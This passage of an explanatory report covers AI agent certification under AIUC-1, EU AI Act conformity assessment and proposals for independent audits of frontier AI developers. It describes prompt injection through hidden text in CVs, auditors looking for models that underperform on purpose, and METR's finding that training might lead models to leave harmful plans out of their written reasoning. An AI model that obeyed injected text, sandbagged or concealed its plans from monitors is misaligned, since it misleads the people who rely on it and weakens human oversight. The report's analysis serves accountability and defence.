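The certificate lasts 12 months, with new tests at least every three months. AIUC adds the latest results to the audit report, which Meyer said is about a hundred pages long. If the shop changed its model the day after a test, the next outside test might be three months away. Until then, the standard relies on the shop to approve the change and test it internally. Testing every three months is still much more frequent than ISO/IEC 42001 requires.

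### What Cursor has published

Cursor makes a code editor whose agents write software, run commands and change files. Moras gives the company's account of its certification in *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability*. The tests covered Cursor's main agent products, including the editor and the agents that run in the cloud, in a "representative enterprise configuration". Two rounds of testing covered "several thousand scenarios" involving risks such as insecure code, dangerous commands and deleted data. Schellman audited the controls. Moras reports that Cursor passed and that its safeguards held in both ordinary and hostile conditions.

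He doesn't give the exact number of tests, the failure rate or any individual finding, though a customer would want to know which dangerous commands, if any, got through. He also doesn't explain why there were two rounds. The second may have checked fixes for problems found in the first, or covered different products.

The testers used Cursor's rules and hooks, which let a customer shape the agent's behaviour and insert checks around its actions, and Auto-review, which evaluates risky commands before they run. A customer who sets up few rules or hooks may be using a less protected product than the one AIUC tested. Moras does not list the settings in the "representative" configuration or name the underlying models.

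Other certified companies have published slightly different details:

| Company | Products named | Tests | Failure rate published in the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Editor and cloud agents | "Several thousand" | No |
| UiPath | IXP (document processing), Agents and Autopilot | More than 2,000 | No |
| ElevenLabs | Voice agents | 5,835 in 14 risk categories | No |

The UiPath figures come from a press release by UiPath (2026), which sells automation software. The release gives one total for all the products, so a customer can't tell how many tests were run on each. ElevenLabs' total averages about 417 tests per risk category. If an agent passed all 417 tests in a category, and the tests were independent and representative, the results would support a failure rate below about 0.7%. Limebear writes that AIUC-1 produces pass and fail rates for each category, but doesn't include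 ElevenLabs' rates.

Customers can learn much more about the certification than the public can, because Cursor offers them the full report, with the scope and detailed test results, through its trust portal. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded that Cursor added the certificate to its security page in August and makes reports available on request.

### What a buyer can't see from the badge

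A buyer can learn from an AIUC-1 badge on a website that some product passed some edition of the standard, but not which version of the agent AIUC tested, which tools it could use, or which data it could reach. Fieldguide, another certified company, warns that a vendor could certify a general chatbot and leave the agent its customers use untested.

Public registers don't necessarily help. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025) names the company, describes its sales-coaching platform and gives the standard as "AIUC-1 v1.0". It doesn't include the agent's version, tools, data flows or test results. The entry is dated 21 July 2025 and has no expiry date. Certificates last a year, so a reader can't tell from the entry whether Alpharun's is still valid.

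Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as an agent and which agents to submit. AIUC has since proposed a definition to the Financial Stability Board, and a broader definition of "agentic system" that includes tools, permissions, memory and human oversight. If AIUC required every certificate to list those parts, it would answer most of this objection.

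Even a precise scope can't cover what the customer does later. Suppose a bank installs Cursor and connects it to a database of customer accounts. AIUC may have tested how Cursor handles outside tools in general, but it hasn't tested the bank's connection, permissions or approval rules. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a supplier's certificate does not show whether a bank has configured and controlled a particular use properly. It wants banks to review their own deployments.

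The same problem arises when one company builds an agent on another's certified platform, because the platform's certification does not extend to the agent. According to Limebear, ElevenLabs' customers start with up to 75% of the requirements already met. One of them, the Italian property site Immobiliare.it, certified its own voice agent in four weeks.

Buyers should therefore ask for the report and compare its scope with the product they plan to use. They should also ask for the latest quarterly results, because the agent may have changed since the original results.

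### One company in four roles

AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and earns money from the insurance. Zeltser considers this combination of roles the most consequential question about the scheme, and cites the critic Zack Korman, who has argued that it creates a conflict of interest at every step.

AIUC has financial reasons to be generous when it certifies an agent. The company under test pays for its certification and may not come back if it fails, and AIUC can earn money from an insurance policy only if there is a certified agent to insure. As author of the standard, AIUC decides how much outside testing an agent needs, and for now it does that testing itself. It also helps companies fix their gaps before judging the result, which ISO's rules forbid certifiers to do for their ISO/IEC 42001 clients.

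The outside auditors provide some protection. Schellman, for instance, says it works only as an assessor, not as a consultant. But the vendor chooses its auditor, and a firm known for quick, easy audits may attract more clients. AIUC accredits the auditors and checks their work, so an auditor that criticised AIUC's tests could put its accreditation at risk. No outside accreditation body oversees the scheme.

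Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings. Companies that issue bonds pay the agencies that rate them, and this helped inflate ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. An agency that gave an honest but unwelcome rating could lose the customer to a competitor.

The comparison is good but not exact. A vendor that fails AIUC's tests can't take the same standard to a more lenient tester, because only AIUC does the testing. This is part of Dattani's argument for keeping testing in-house. He told Security & GRC Decoded that it is very hard to know whether somebody else has run thousands of tests rigorously, and that he wants to keep the standard from being "hollowed out" as he thinks SOC 2 was. He is right that competition between testers could lower standards, but if AIUC's own tests are too easy, nobody else is in a position to expose them. AIUC plans to let other firms do the testing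 and has said that it is working out how to check them.

AIUC's main reply is that insurance gives it a reason to be strict. As Zeltser summarises the founders' argument, AIUC would itself lose money if the agents it certified caused losses. Credit-rating agencies did not usually lose money when a bond they had rated defaulted. If AIUC does bear losses on the agents it certifies, it has a reason to reject a dangerous one even when the client is paying.

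The strength of that reason depends on the contracts. Dattani said that AIUC built the policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London, and that those insurers pay it a fee for the certification data. He argued that AIUC has every reason to keep its standards high if its revenue depends on how well it prices the policy. That leaves open how much AIUC would lose after a claim. The risk of losing fees would be a much weaker incentive than having to pay the claims. If an agent causes a $2 million loss under a policy that earned AIUC $15,000, and the insurer pays the whole loss, AIUC risks only future fees and some of its reputation.

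The incentive also has gaps. Certified companies don't have to buy the insurance, and when an uninsured agent fails, no claim can affect AIUC's fees. Some harms may never lead to a claim, such as an agent being slightly ruder to customers with poor English. Claims can also take years, while certification fees arrive immediately.

On the other hand, the insurers have their own money at stake and good reason to question weak tests. They could refuse to cover certain agents or charge more for them. Dattani hopes that insurers will eventually reward safeguards that work, and gives the example of an American insurer that offered a discount for airbags in the 1950s. (The date must be wrong, since carmakers did not sell cars with airbags until the 1970s.)

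The critics have the stronger case for now. The insurance probably makes AIUC more careful than a certifier that earns only fees, but AIUC hasn't shown that its possible losses are large compared with its income from certificates. AIUC disclosed its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and warned that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could create "correlated false confidence". That warning applies to AIUC-1 as long as one company runs all the tests.

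### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Claims data would be the most direct evidence of whether AIUC's tests measure real risk. If they do, agents that did well in the tests should lead to fewer and smaller claims than agents that barely passed. Comparing certified agents with uncertified ones would be harder, because the policy is designed for certified companies and its records won't include uncertified agents. Serious claims may also be rare. Even if 300 insured agents went a full year without one, that would only support an annual rate below about 1% per agent.

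AIUC and its insurers do not appear to have published such figures yet. AIUC could publish other evidence much sooner, such as how many agents failed their first round of tests, how many never earned a certificate, and how many lost one after a quarterly retest. A low final failure rate alone would be ambiguous, because companies fix weaknesses during the certification process. If almost no agents failed even the first round, the tests might be too easy, or the first companies to apply may be the careful ones.

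An independent laboratory could also test a few certified agents in the same configuration, using its own attacks. If it found serious weaknesses that AIUC had missed, the critics would have concrete evidence. Results similar to AIUC's would support its claim that its tests are rigorous.

AIUC could answer the narrower question about incentives by disclosing its contracts, at least in outline. Buyers would need to know what share of its income comes from certification fees, how its insurance fees change after a large claim, and whether it ever has to pay part of a claim itself.

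## Proving conformity under the EU AI Act

A company that sells an AI agent without an AIUC-1 certificate risks only losing some customers. Once the EU AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems apply, however, the provider will need a conformity assessment before it may sell such a system in the EU or put it to use there. Under the Act, the provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. A company that uses the system is called a deployer.

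The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment but not customer service, so the shop's refund agent isn't high-risk. Suppose a small company sells a hiring tool that uses a language model to read CVs and rank applicants for a recruiter.

### The requirements and the documentation

Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements for the system:

| Article | What the provider must do | Example for the hiring tool |
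|---|---|---|
| 9. Risk management | Find and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, before and after release | The tool may rank parents lower because of career breaks |
| 10. Data | Use suitable data and look for bias | Past hiring decisions in the training data may have been unfair |
| 11. Documentation | Write the technical documentation before release and keep it current | One file for each release |
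| 12. Logging | Make the system record events automatically | A record of each ranking and the release that produced it |
| 13. Transparency | Give deployers usable instructions, including known limitations | A warning that the tool ranks French CVs less accurately |
| 14. Human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system | A button for changing the ranking |
| 15. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an "appropriate" level of each | Resistance to instructions hidden in a CV |

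None of these articles contains a pass mark. The provider chooses its own targets and has to defend them in the technical documentation.

Annex IV of the Act lists what that documentation contains. For the hiring tool, it would describe the intended purpose, version, training data, risks and arrangements for human oversight. It would also include test reports dated and signed by the responsible people, the cybersecurity measures and a plan for monitoring the tool after its release. The provider lists the standards it applied and, where it applied none, explains how it met the requirement. Together, these records provide the evidence that links each article to a verdict on whether the tool complies.

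The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, allows small companies to provide the same elements on a simplified form. The Commission still has to design the form.

### Choosing the route

The Act has several assessment procedures. A provider can find the right one by working through these steps in order:

1. **Regulated products.** If the AI is a safety component of a toy, a lift, a medical device or another product in Section A of Annex I, or is itself such a product, the provider checks whether the law on that product requires a third-party assessment. If so, it follows that law's procedure and adds the AI Act's requirements. This route takes precedence even if the system's use also appears in Annex III.
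2. **Vehicles, aircraft and machinery.** The laws for these sectors govern the assessment. The 2026 amendments moved machinery into this group.
3. **Other uses.** If Annex III doesn't list the intended use, the system needs no conformity assessment. A system that performs only a narrow task, such as converting CVs to a single format, can also be exempt, but the provider must document its reasons and register the system.
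4. **Most uses in Annex III.** For education, employment, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and the other areas in points 2 to 8, the provider assesses itself under a procedure called internal control.
5. **Biometrics.** For the systems in point 1, such as face recognition, the provider may choose between internal control and an outside body, but only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise it must use the outside body.

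(A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request. Common specifications are requirements that the Commission can adopt itself if suitable standards don't arrive.)

The hiring tool stops at step 4. Under Annex VI, its provider checks, without anyone outside the company taking part, that its quality management system meets Article 17, that the technical documentation shows the tool meets the requirements, and that the development process and monitoring match the documentation.

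The outside body, called a notified body, is a certifier or laboratory that a national authority has designated for this work. Under Annex VII, it audits the quality management system and examines the technical documentation. It can inspect the training data, demand further evidence, and run its own tests if it finds the provider's tests inadequate. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the model. Its certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years, during which the body carries out periodic audits.

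On both routes, the provider finishes by signing an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the system's compliance, and adding the CE mark. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its number follows the mark, so a recruiter who sees a CE mark without a number can conclude that the provider assessed itself. In ISO/IEC's terms, the hiring tool has a first-party declaration, although many buyers will probably mistake the mark for official approval. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that the mark doesn't shield the provider from liability for a defective product either.

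The Graz researchers assessed their film software themselves, as described earlier. Under step 5, it would probably need assessment by a notified body, because emotion recognition counts as biometrics.

That body would have to be designated for the right kind of system. The amendments list codes for this purpose. AIB 0203 stands for emotion recognition, AIH 0204 for machine learning on images and video, and AIH 0401 for emerging technologies including "Agentic AI". Bodies that already assess medical devices or toys may assess the AI in them without a separate designation, if an authority has checked that they meet certain requirements for notified bodies. But they must apply for designation by 28 January 2028, half a year before the AI rules for those products take effect.

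### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for regulated products. The European Union postponed both dates, mainly because the standards and the national authorities weren't ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment |
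| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act, marks additions in green and deletions in red.

Systems already on the market are exempt from assessment until their design changes significantly. If the provider lawfully sells a first copy of the hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model after 2 December. This gives providers a reason to release products early and avoid redesigning them, even when a redesign would make them safer. The exemption probably won't last long for most AI products, because their developers change them so often.

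### Following Article 15 to a test report

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. The protection must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Where appropriate, it must cover poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model make mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

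One obvious attack on the hiring tool is prompt injection. An applicant adds a line in white text on a white background, telling the model to put this CV first. The recruiter can't see the line, but the model reads it. The provider could get from the legal duty to the evidence like this:

| Step | Where the Act requires it | The provider's entry | What the provider had to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
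| Duty | Article 15(5) | Applicants must not be able to manipulate the ranking | Which attacks are relevant |
| Risk | Article 9 | Hidden instructions move a weak applicant up | How likely and how harmful this is |
| Control | Annex IV, point 2(h) | The tool turns each CV into an image and reads only the visible text | Which protection is "appropriate" |
| Test plan | Article 9(8) | A doctored CV must not rise by more than five places; failure rate below 1% | The measure and the threshold |
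| Evidence | Annex IV, point 2(g) | Signed report: one failure in 300 doctored CVs | The sample size and how to interpret it |

Article 9(8) requires the provider to define its metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" before testing, but the Act doesn't specify how to compare a result with the threshold. Two honest providers could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence. Suppose the threshold is a 1% failure rate and a system fails once in 300 tests. One provider could report a pass because the observed rate is 0.33%. A stricter provider would report a fail because, by the Clopper-Pearson method, the test supports with 95% confidence only a failure rate below about 1.6%. With one failure, the provider would need 473 tests to support a rate below 1% at the same confidence.

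A control that reads only the visible text stops white-on-white instructions, but an applicant could still put the instruction in tiny grey print at the bottom of the page. If all the hidden instructions in the 300 test CVs are in white text, the signed report won't show this gap.

A product that also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity duties in Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements and its declaration of conformity covers those duties. The provider still has to show that the system is accurate and robust. This route is also at an early stage. The first standard to support the Cyber Resilience Act came out on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

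### One cited standard

Harmonised standards are meant to reduce the legal uncertainty that providers would face if they had to defend every choice from scratch. If the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, so authorities treat the system as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Providers don't have to use the standard, but those that don't must show for themselves that their systems meet those requirements.

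The Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards in May 2023. They missed the first deadline in April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). In July 2026 they published EN 18286, on quality management, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes as the first standard supporting the Act. The Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

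EN 18286 resembles ISO/IEC 42001, and CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft has an annex that maps the clauses of one to the other. But ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company set many of its own objectives, whereas the draft of EN 18286 describes quality as compliance with all the AI Act's requirements for providers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate brings no presumption of conformity with the Act. The draft covers changes to AI systems, monitoring after release, serious incidents and suppliers. It also describes how to consult affected people about their fundamental rights, though only in an "informative" annex, which is not binding.

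The presumption from EN 18286 reportedly covers only Article 17(1), which lists the elements of a quality management system, and the first sentence of Article 11(1). That sentence requires the provider to write the technical documentation before release and keep it up to date, but doesn't specify what the documentation must contain. The hiring tool's provider could follow EN 18286 fully and still have no presumption that the tool is accurate, fair or secure.

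In late October the other standards were still in development:

| Requirement | Cited standard |
|---|---|
| Article 9, risk management | None; prEN 18228 is a draft |
| Article 10, data | None |
| Article 11, content of the documentation | None |
| Article 12, logging | None; prEN 18229-1 is a draft |
| Articles 13 and 14, transparency and human oversight | None |
| Article 15, accuracy and robustness | None |
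| Article 15, cybersecurity | None; prEN 18282 is a draft |
| Article 17, quality management system | EN 18286 |

National standards bodies received CEN-CENELEC's draft on risk management, *AI Risk Management* (2026), for comment in May. CEN-CENELEC's drafts on logging, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and on cybersecurity, *prEN 18282* (2026), date from the middle of the year. Common specifications could fill the gaps, but they are also delayed, according to the July amendments.

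The missing standards also limit which assessment route a provider can choose. A provider of face recognition can't yet choose internal control, because that requires fully applying standards that don't exist yet. Some product laws similarly let manufacturers skip the outside assessment if they apply harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the amended Act allows this only when harmonised standards or common specifications cover all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. EN 18286 falls far short of covering them all.

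These documents will largely determine what "appropriate" means in practice, so it matters who writes them and how. On 27 November, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Procedures borrowed from product law

For AI in regulated products, the Act uses procedures from laws on toys, lifts, medical devices and other products. Most of these laws are older than the Act. Jacobs and colleagues mapped the procedures and found several that suit AI badly. All four authors work at Germany's national accreditation body, which oversees certifiers and could gain work if more products needed outside assessment. They state that the article doesn't necessarily reflect the body's views.

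Their most serious objection concerns which systems are classed as high-risk. An AI safety component counts as high-risk only if the product it belongs to needs a third-party assessment. Software used to inform treatment decisions that could kill a patient is in the EU's highest risk class for medical devices. But if the software is custom-made and not implanted, it needs no third-party assessment, so the AI in it is not high-risk under this rule and Articles 9 to 15 don't apply to it. The July amendments changed the definition of a safety component but kept the third-party assessment condition.

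The rule also doesn't account for how AI changes a product. A machine that was harmless enough to need no outside assessment may become more dangerous when a neural network controls its emergency stop. The lawmakers knew about this and warned in the Act's introduction that product laws don't deal with risks specific to AI. The machinery regulation partly solved the problem by requiring outside assessment of safety functions that use self-evolving machine learning, but most of the other product laws have no such provision.

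Jacobs and colleagues also doubt that the procedures themselves are suitable. Under one common combination, a notified body examines a specimen of the product, and the manufacturer then ensures that every copy matches it. This suits a product that stays the same, such as a wooden train, but a talking toy may receive a new language model a month after the examination, and nobody has to audit how its manufacturer handles such changes. They argue that a single inspection is inconclusive for systems that keep learning or that nobody can fully explain, and that an assessor also needs to examine the organisation and keep checking.

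The Commission had proposed adding an audit of the quality management system for these products, but its proposal also deleted the rules under which notified bodies examine the technical documentation and run tests. Jacobs and colleagues warned that a notified body could then have approved some systems without assessing the AI itself. The final amendments avoid this problem because Article 43(3) now requires the audit, continuing surveillance and the technical checks. The article by Jacobs and colleagues appeared nine days after the amendments were signed but discusses only the proposal, so this part of their criticism is largely resolved.

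The objection to internal control still stands. The provider of the hiring tool assesses its own quality management system once, with no equivalent of the periodic audits under Annex VII. The provider must keep monitoring the tool, but no outside body routinely checks whether it does.

There is a reasonable case for self-assessment, however. The Commission's guide to EU product rules advises lawmakers to choose the least burdensome procedure that suits the product and its hazards. The AI Act's introduction says outside assessment should stay limited "at least in an initial phase" because existing certifiers have experience in product safety, whereas a hiring tool mainly threatens fundamental rights. Requiring outside assessment for every system in Annex III now could also leave providers waiting for the few qualified bodies. The provider knows its system best and remains legally responsible,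 and authorities can demand the documentation later.

These are good arguments for starting with self-assessment, but they will get weaker as certifiers gain experience. They also depend on authorities asking for the files. A rejected applicant never sees the hiring tool's documentation and may not know that a model ranked the CV, while the recruiter has little reason to investigate applicants who were never invited. An unfair ranking could therefore go unnoticed for years unless an authority looks for it. Requiring outside assessment for a random sample of self-assessed systems would cost much less than requiring it for all of them, and would show how often providers pass systems that should have failed.

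### When the system changes

A provider needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

| Change to the hiring tool | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| A clearer layout for the results page | No, unless it affects something like human oversight |
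| Monthly retraining within limits set out in the original documentation | No |
| An unplanned switch to another language model | Yes, if it affects compliance |
| Ranking employees for dismissal as well as applicants | Yes, because the purpose has changed |

The third row is awkward because the provider has to repeat many of the accuracy, bias and security tests to find out whether the new model affects compliance. Those tests make up much of the work of a new assessment.

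For systems that keep learning, the Act lets the provider describe future changes in advance in the technical documentation, along with the measures that will keep the system compliant. A good entry for the hiring tool might read: "We retrain the model each month on new CVs. We release it only if its accuracy on a fixed test set stays above 90% and the gap between men and women stays below three percentage points." A third party could later check whether the provider kept to this. An entry such as "we continually improve the model" would cover almost any change and should not count.

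It is unclear whether a provider can declare in advance that it will switch models. The exemption in Article 43(4) mentions only systems that continue to learn after release, but the definition of a substantial modification excludes any change that the provider planned in the original assessment. On the broader reading, a provider could declare that it will adopt newer models if they pass the same tests. This would be convenient, but a new model can fail in ways that the old tests don't cover.

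The two routes also differ in who decides whether a change to the system requires a new assessment. If a notified body issued the certificate, the provider must report any change that could affect compliance to that body, which then makes the decision. Under internal control, the provider decides for itself and has a financial interest in calling the change minor.

A customer can also become the provider. If a recruitment agency fine-tunes the hiring tool on its own past decisions and this counts as a substantial modification, the agency takes over the provider's duties. The same happens if it turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants. Under the amended Article 25, the original provider must then supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk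 one. Many developers of general-purpose chatbots will presumably add this restriction to their terms.

### Measuring continuously

A provider whose product changes every month could use the continuing assessment in ETSI's TS 104 008, which came out in January 2026. ETSI calls it continuous auditing-based conformity assessment. For the hiring tool, the cycle could run roughly as follows:

1. The provider fixes the scope, including the release, the requirements and the people responsible.
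2. It turns each requirement into something measurable and sets a limit, such as a gap of three percentage points between men and women.
3. Software collects the data from logs and from tests that run every night.
4. A program compares the results with the limits and writes a report.
5. If the tool exceeds a limit, the provider corrects or withdraws it. The cycle then starts again, on schedule or after an update.

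Steps 3 and 4 are easy to automate. A program can send the tool hundreds of doctored CVs every night, check that the logs are complete, confirm which release is running, and block any update that fails. These checks would be good evidence that monthly retraining stays within the declared limits, and better than a two-year-old test report.

The first two steps require human judgement, because no program can decide whether a gap of three points is acceptable. A poor limit also does more damage in a continuous system, which will report passing results every morning until somebody questions the limit.

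Some measures need data that the provider can't get. For example, the provider can't measure how often the tool wrongly rejects good applicants, because there is no record of how rejected applicants would have performed in the job. Human oversight is also hard to measure. If a log shows that recruiters changed only 1% of the rankings, the rankings could have been excellent, or nobody may have checked them.

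Frequent testing also produces false alarms. Suppose the provider checks one measure weekly and sets the alarm so that a compliant tool triggers it 5% of the time. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 93%. With 20 measures there would be about one false alarm a week, and staff would soon learn to ignore them. The provider could make the alarm less sensitive, but would then take longer to notice real problems.

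TS 104 008 is a technical specification, not a harmonised standard, so following it brings no presumption of conformity and doesn't change a provider's legal duties. The Act still requires an assessment before release and after a substantial modification. But the specification's results can support the monitoring that the Act requires once a system is on the market. If the gap between men and women rose from two points to four after a retraining, the provider could find out the next morning, withdraw the update and ask recruiters to review the rankings from that night.

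## Outside audits of the leading AI companies

The companies that build the most capable AI models mostly check their own work, and much of the evidence is confidential. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors use non-public information to inspect these companies and publish conclusions that others can rely on.

The proposal applies to developers whose general-purpose models are at most a year behind the best available, and it concentrates on models whose weights are secret. Auditors would check a company's claims about safety and security, and compare what it does with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. They would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour, such as an agent deleting important files; theft of models or data, or tampering with them; and harms that emerge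 as people use AI, such as emotional dependence.

Some of the paper's more than 40 authors, including AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani, work for organisations that could gain business from such audits.

### Why one product isn't enough

An auditor can be right about one product and still mislead readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen:

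- The auditor examines the public chatbot, while the company's engineers use an internal model with broader permissions.
- The company changes a filter, a tool or the system prompt after the audit, so the results describe a configuration that nobody uses any more.
- Each part is safe alone, but the combination isn't. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help to carry it out as an agent that works through many small steps.
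- The company protects its public service well but its model weights badly. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's filters and monitoring.

To avoid these errors, auditors would look at the company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. They would check the hardware because training a large model takes an enormous amount of computing. If a company can't account for much of its chips' time, it may have trained a model that the auditor doesn't know about, or it may simply keep poor records.

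### Four levels of assurance

The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. A high level doesn't mean the company is safe, because an auditor could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are terrible.

The levels depend heavily on how much access the auditor has. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of how the model works, such as its written reasoning, and white-box access includes the weights and everything that happens inside the model.

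| Level | Time | Typical access | Rough cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training and test logs; interviews across departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
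| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; any process, decision or relevant employee | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs and inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The paper's estimates date from January 2026. It describes the costs as very uncertain, and the dates for the two highest levels assume large investments soon.

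At AAL-1, auditors test one system for dangerous capabilities, try some attacks and read what the company gives them. After three weeks, they might report that they found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. They take most of the company's statements on trust, so they would miss anything it hid. They would also miss abilities that only a very skilled user could bring out.

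At AAL-2, the auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's tests, look for signs that a model underperforms on purpose, and check that the model they tested is the one customers get. They also compare records of release decisions with the official policy. Such an audit could expose a company that had published only its favourable results. The auditors could still miss a secret training run, because they assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

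AAL-3 puts every activity of the company in scope. Auditors watch major decisions as the company makes them, and software monitors its training runs and releases. Someone other than the company pays for the audit, and an oversight body receives the full reports. The auditors should catch most concealment, but might miss it if the company has tampered with the monitoring software.

At AAL-4, auditors assume that a rich and determined company is trying to cheat. Several independent teams make unannounced visits, use remote attestation, take hardware apart to look for tampering, and reward employees who report hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China. Even these auditors could miss a completely new method of evasion.

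AAL-1 is the recommended minimum for all frontier developers, and AAL-2 is the recommended near-term goal for the most advanced. AAL-2 seems more important for customers, because at AAL-1 even a careful auditor can repeat a company's mistake.

### How auditors could see secrets

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this material secret. Rivals and foreign governments would like to steal model weights, and a detailed description of a safeguard could help somebody defeat it.

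Brundage and colleagues borrow several safeguards from company mergers, where buyers need to examine a competitor's secrets before the sale. Auditors could work at the company's offices or on monitored laptops that it issues. A "clean team" could study the most sensitive files and stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. The lead auditor could also divide the work so that few people see everything.

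Technical methods are less mature. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that lets an evaluator run tests inside protected hardware without either side seeing the other's secrets, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. Another idea is to have an AI model summarise documents that are too sensitive to share with the auditor, but somebody would have to check that the summary didn't leave out information unfavourable to the company.

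The auditor has secrets too. The proposal would forbid the company to keep the test questions or train on them without permission.

After the audit, the public would get a summary or redacted report, while the company's board and sometimes a regulator would get the full report. An auditor who has read both versions can say whether the redactions hide anything important.

### A certificate that lapses

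An audit's conclusions may be out of date within days, so Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification". Each certificate lists the conditions it depends on and loses its status when one of them changes.

Suppose an auditor certifies that a chatbot can't reliably help people write malware. The certificate might apply only to version 5.1 of the model, with a filter at a particular setting and access only through the company's own website. If the company loosens the filter, monitoring software detects the change and a public register marks the certificate as "under review" until the auditor has retested the chatbot. The chatbot may be just as safe as before, but the old test results no longer show that. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, by contrast, can remain valid when the model changes.

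Some checks would run more often than others. Auditors might review governance once or twice a year and examine new models or serious incidents as they come up. Software would monitor things that change quickly, such as the model's responses through its programming interface. An early tool called stampr-AI looks for changes in a model's "fingerprint" from outside, so an auditor using it doesn't have to wait for the company to report an update.

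Deciding which changes should suspend a certificate is hard, and the field has not agreed on an answer. Customers would soon ignore suspensions if every edit to a system prompt triggered one, but if only a new model did, the company could loosen its filters and keep the certificate.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

When Brundage and colleagues wrote their proposal, AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had achieved, and most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. METR is a non-profit that evaluates the risks of AI models.

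Anthropic argued in a report that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR read drafts of the report with and without redactions. It also examined test results, descriptions of safeguards and information about how Anthropic used the models, and interviewed an employee.

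Anthropic acknowledged internal miscommunication about whether its training might discourage the models from revealing harmful plans in their written reasoning. Readers of the public report could not have found this problem, which became clear only when METR asked about it during the review. Anthropic said that working with METR helped speed up some changes. The problem was serious for the review because a model's written reasoning is much weaker evidence of good intentions if training has taught the model to leave harmful plans out of it.

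METR could not check everything. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside access in such pilots had so far been limited to things like testing through a programming interface, some internal documents, a single staff interview and the company's private assurances about specific claims, so METR had to rely on Anthropic's word for some of the evidence.

Later reviews contained sharper disagreements. In March 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 presented its evidence mostly clearly, but objected to the reasoning in several places. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR questioned Anthropic's use of a survey, having found in earlier research how hard it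 is to get well-calibrated answers to similar ones. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before fully automating it.

METR published two versions of the May review, one covering Anthropic's report as METR first received it and one accounting for changes that Anthropic was expected to make. METR recommends reading the original version. Publishing it is good practice because readers can see what was wrong before the company fixed it, which the public announcements of AIUC-1 certificates don't reveal.

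The May review also shows how quickly a scope can become too narrow. It applies only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and METR had to add that it doesn't cover the newer Claude Mythos Preview.

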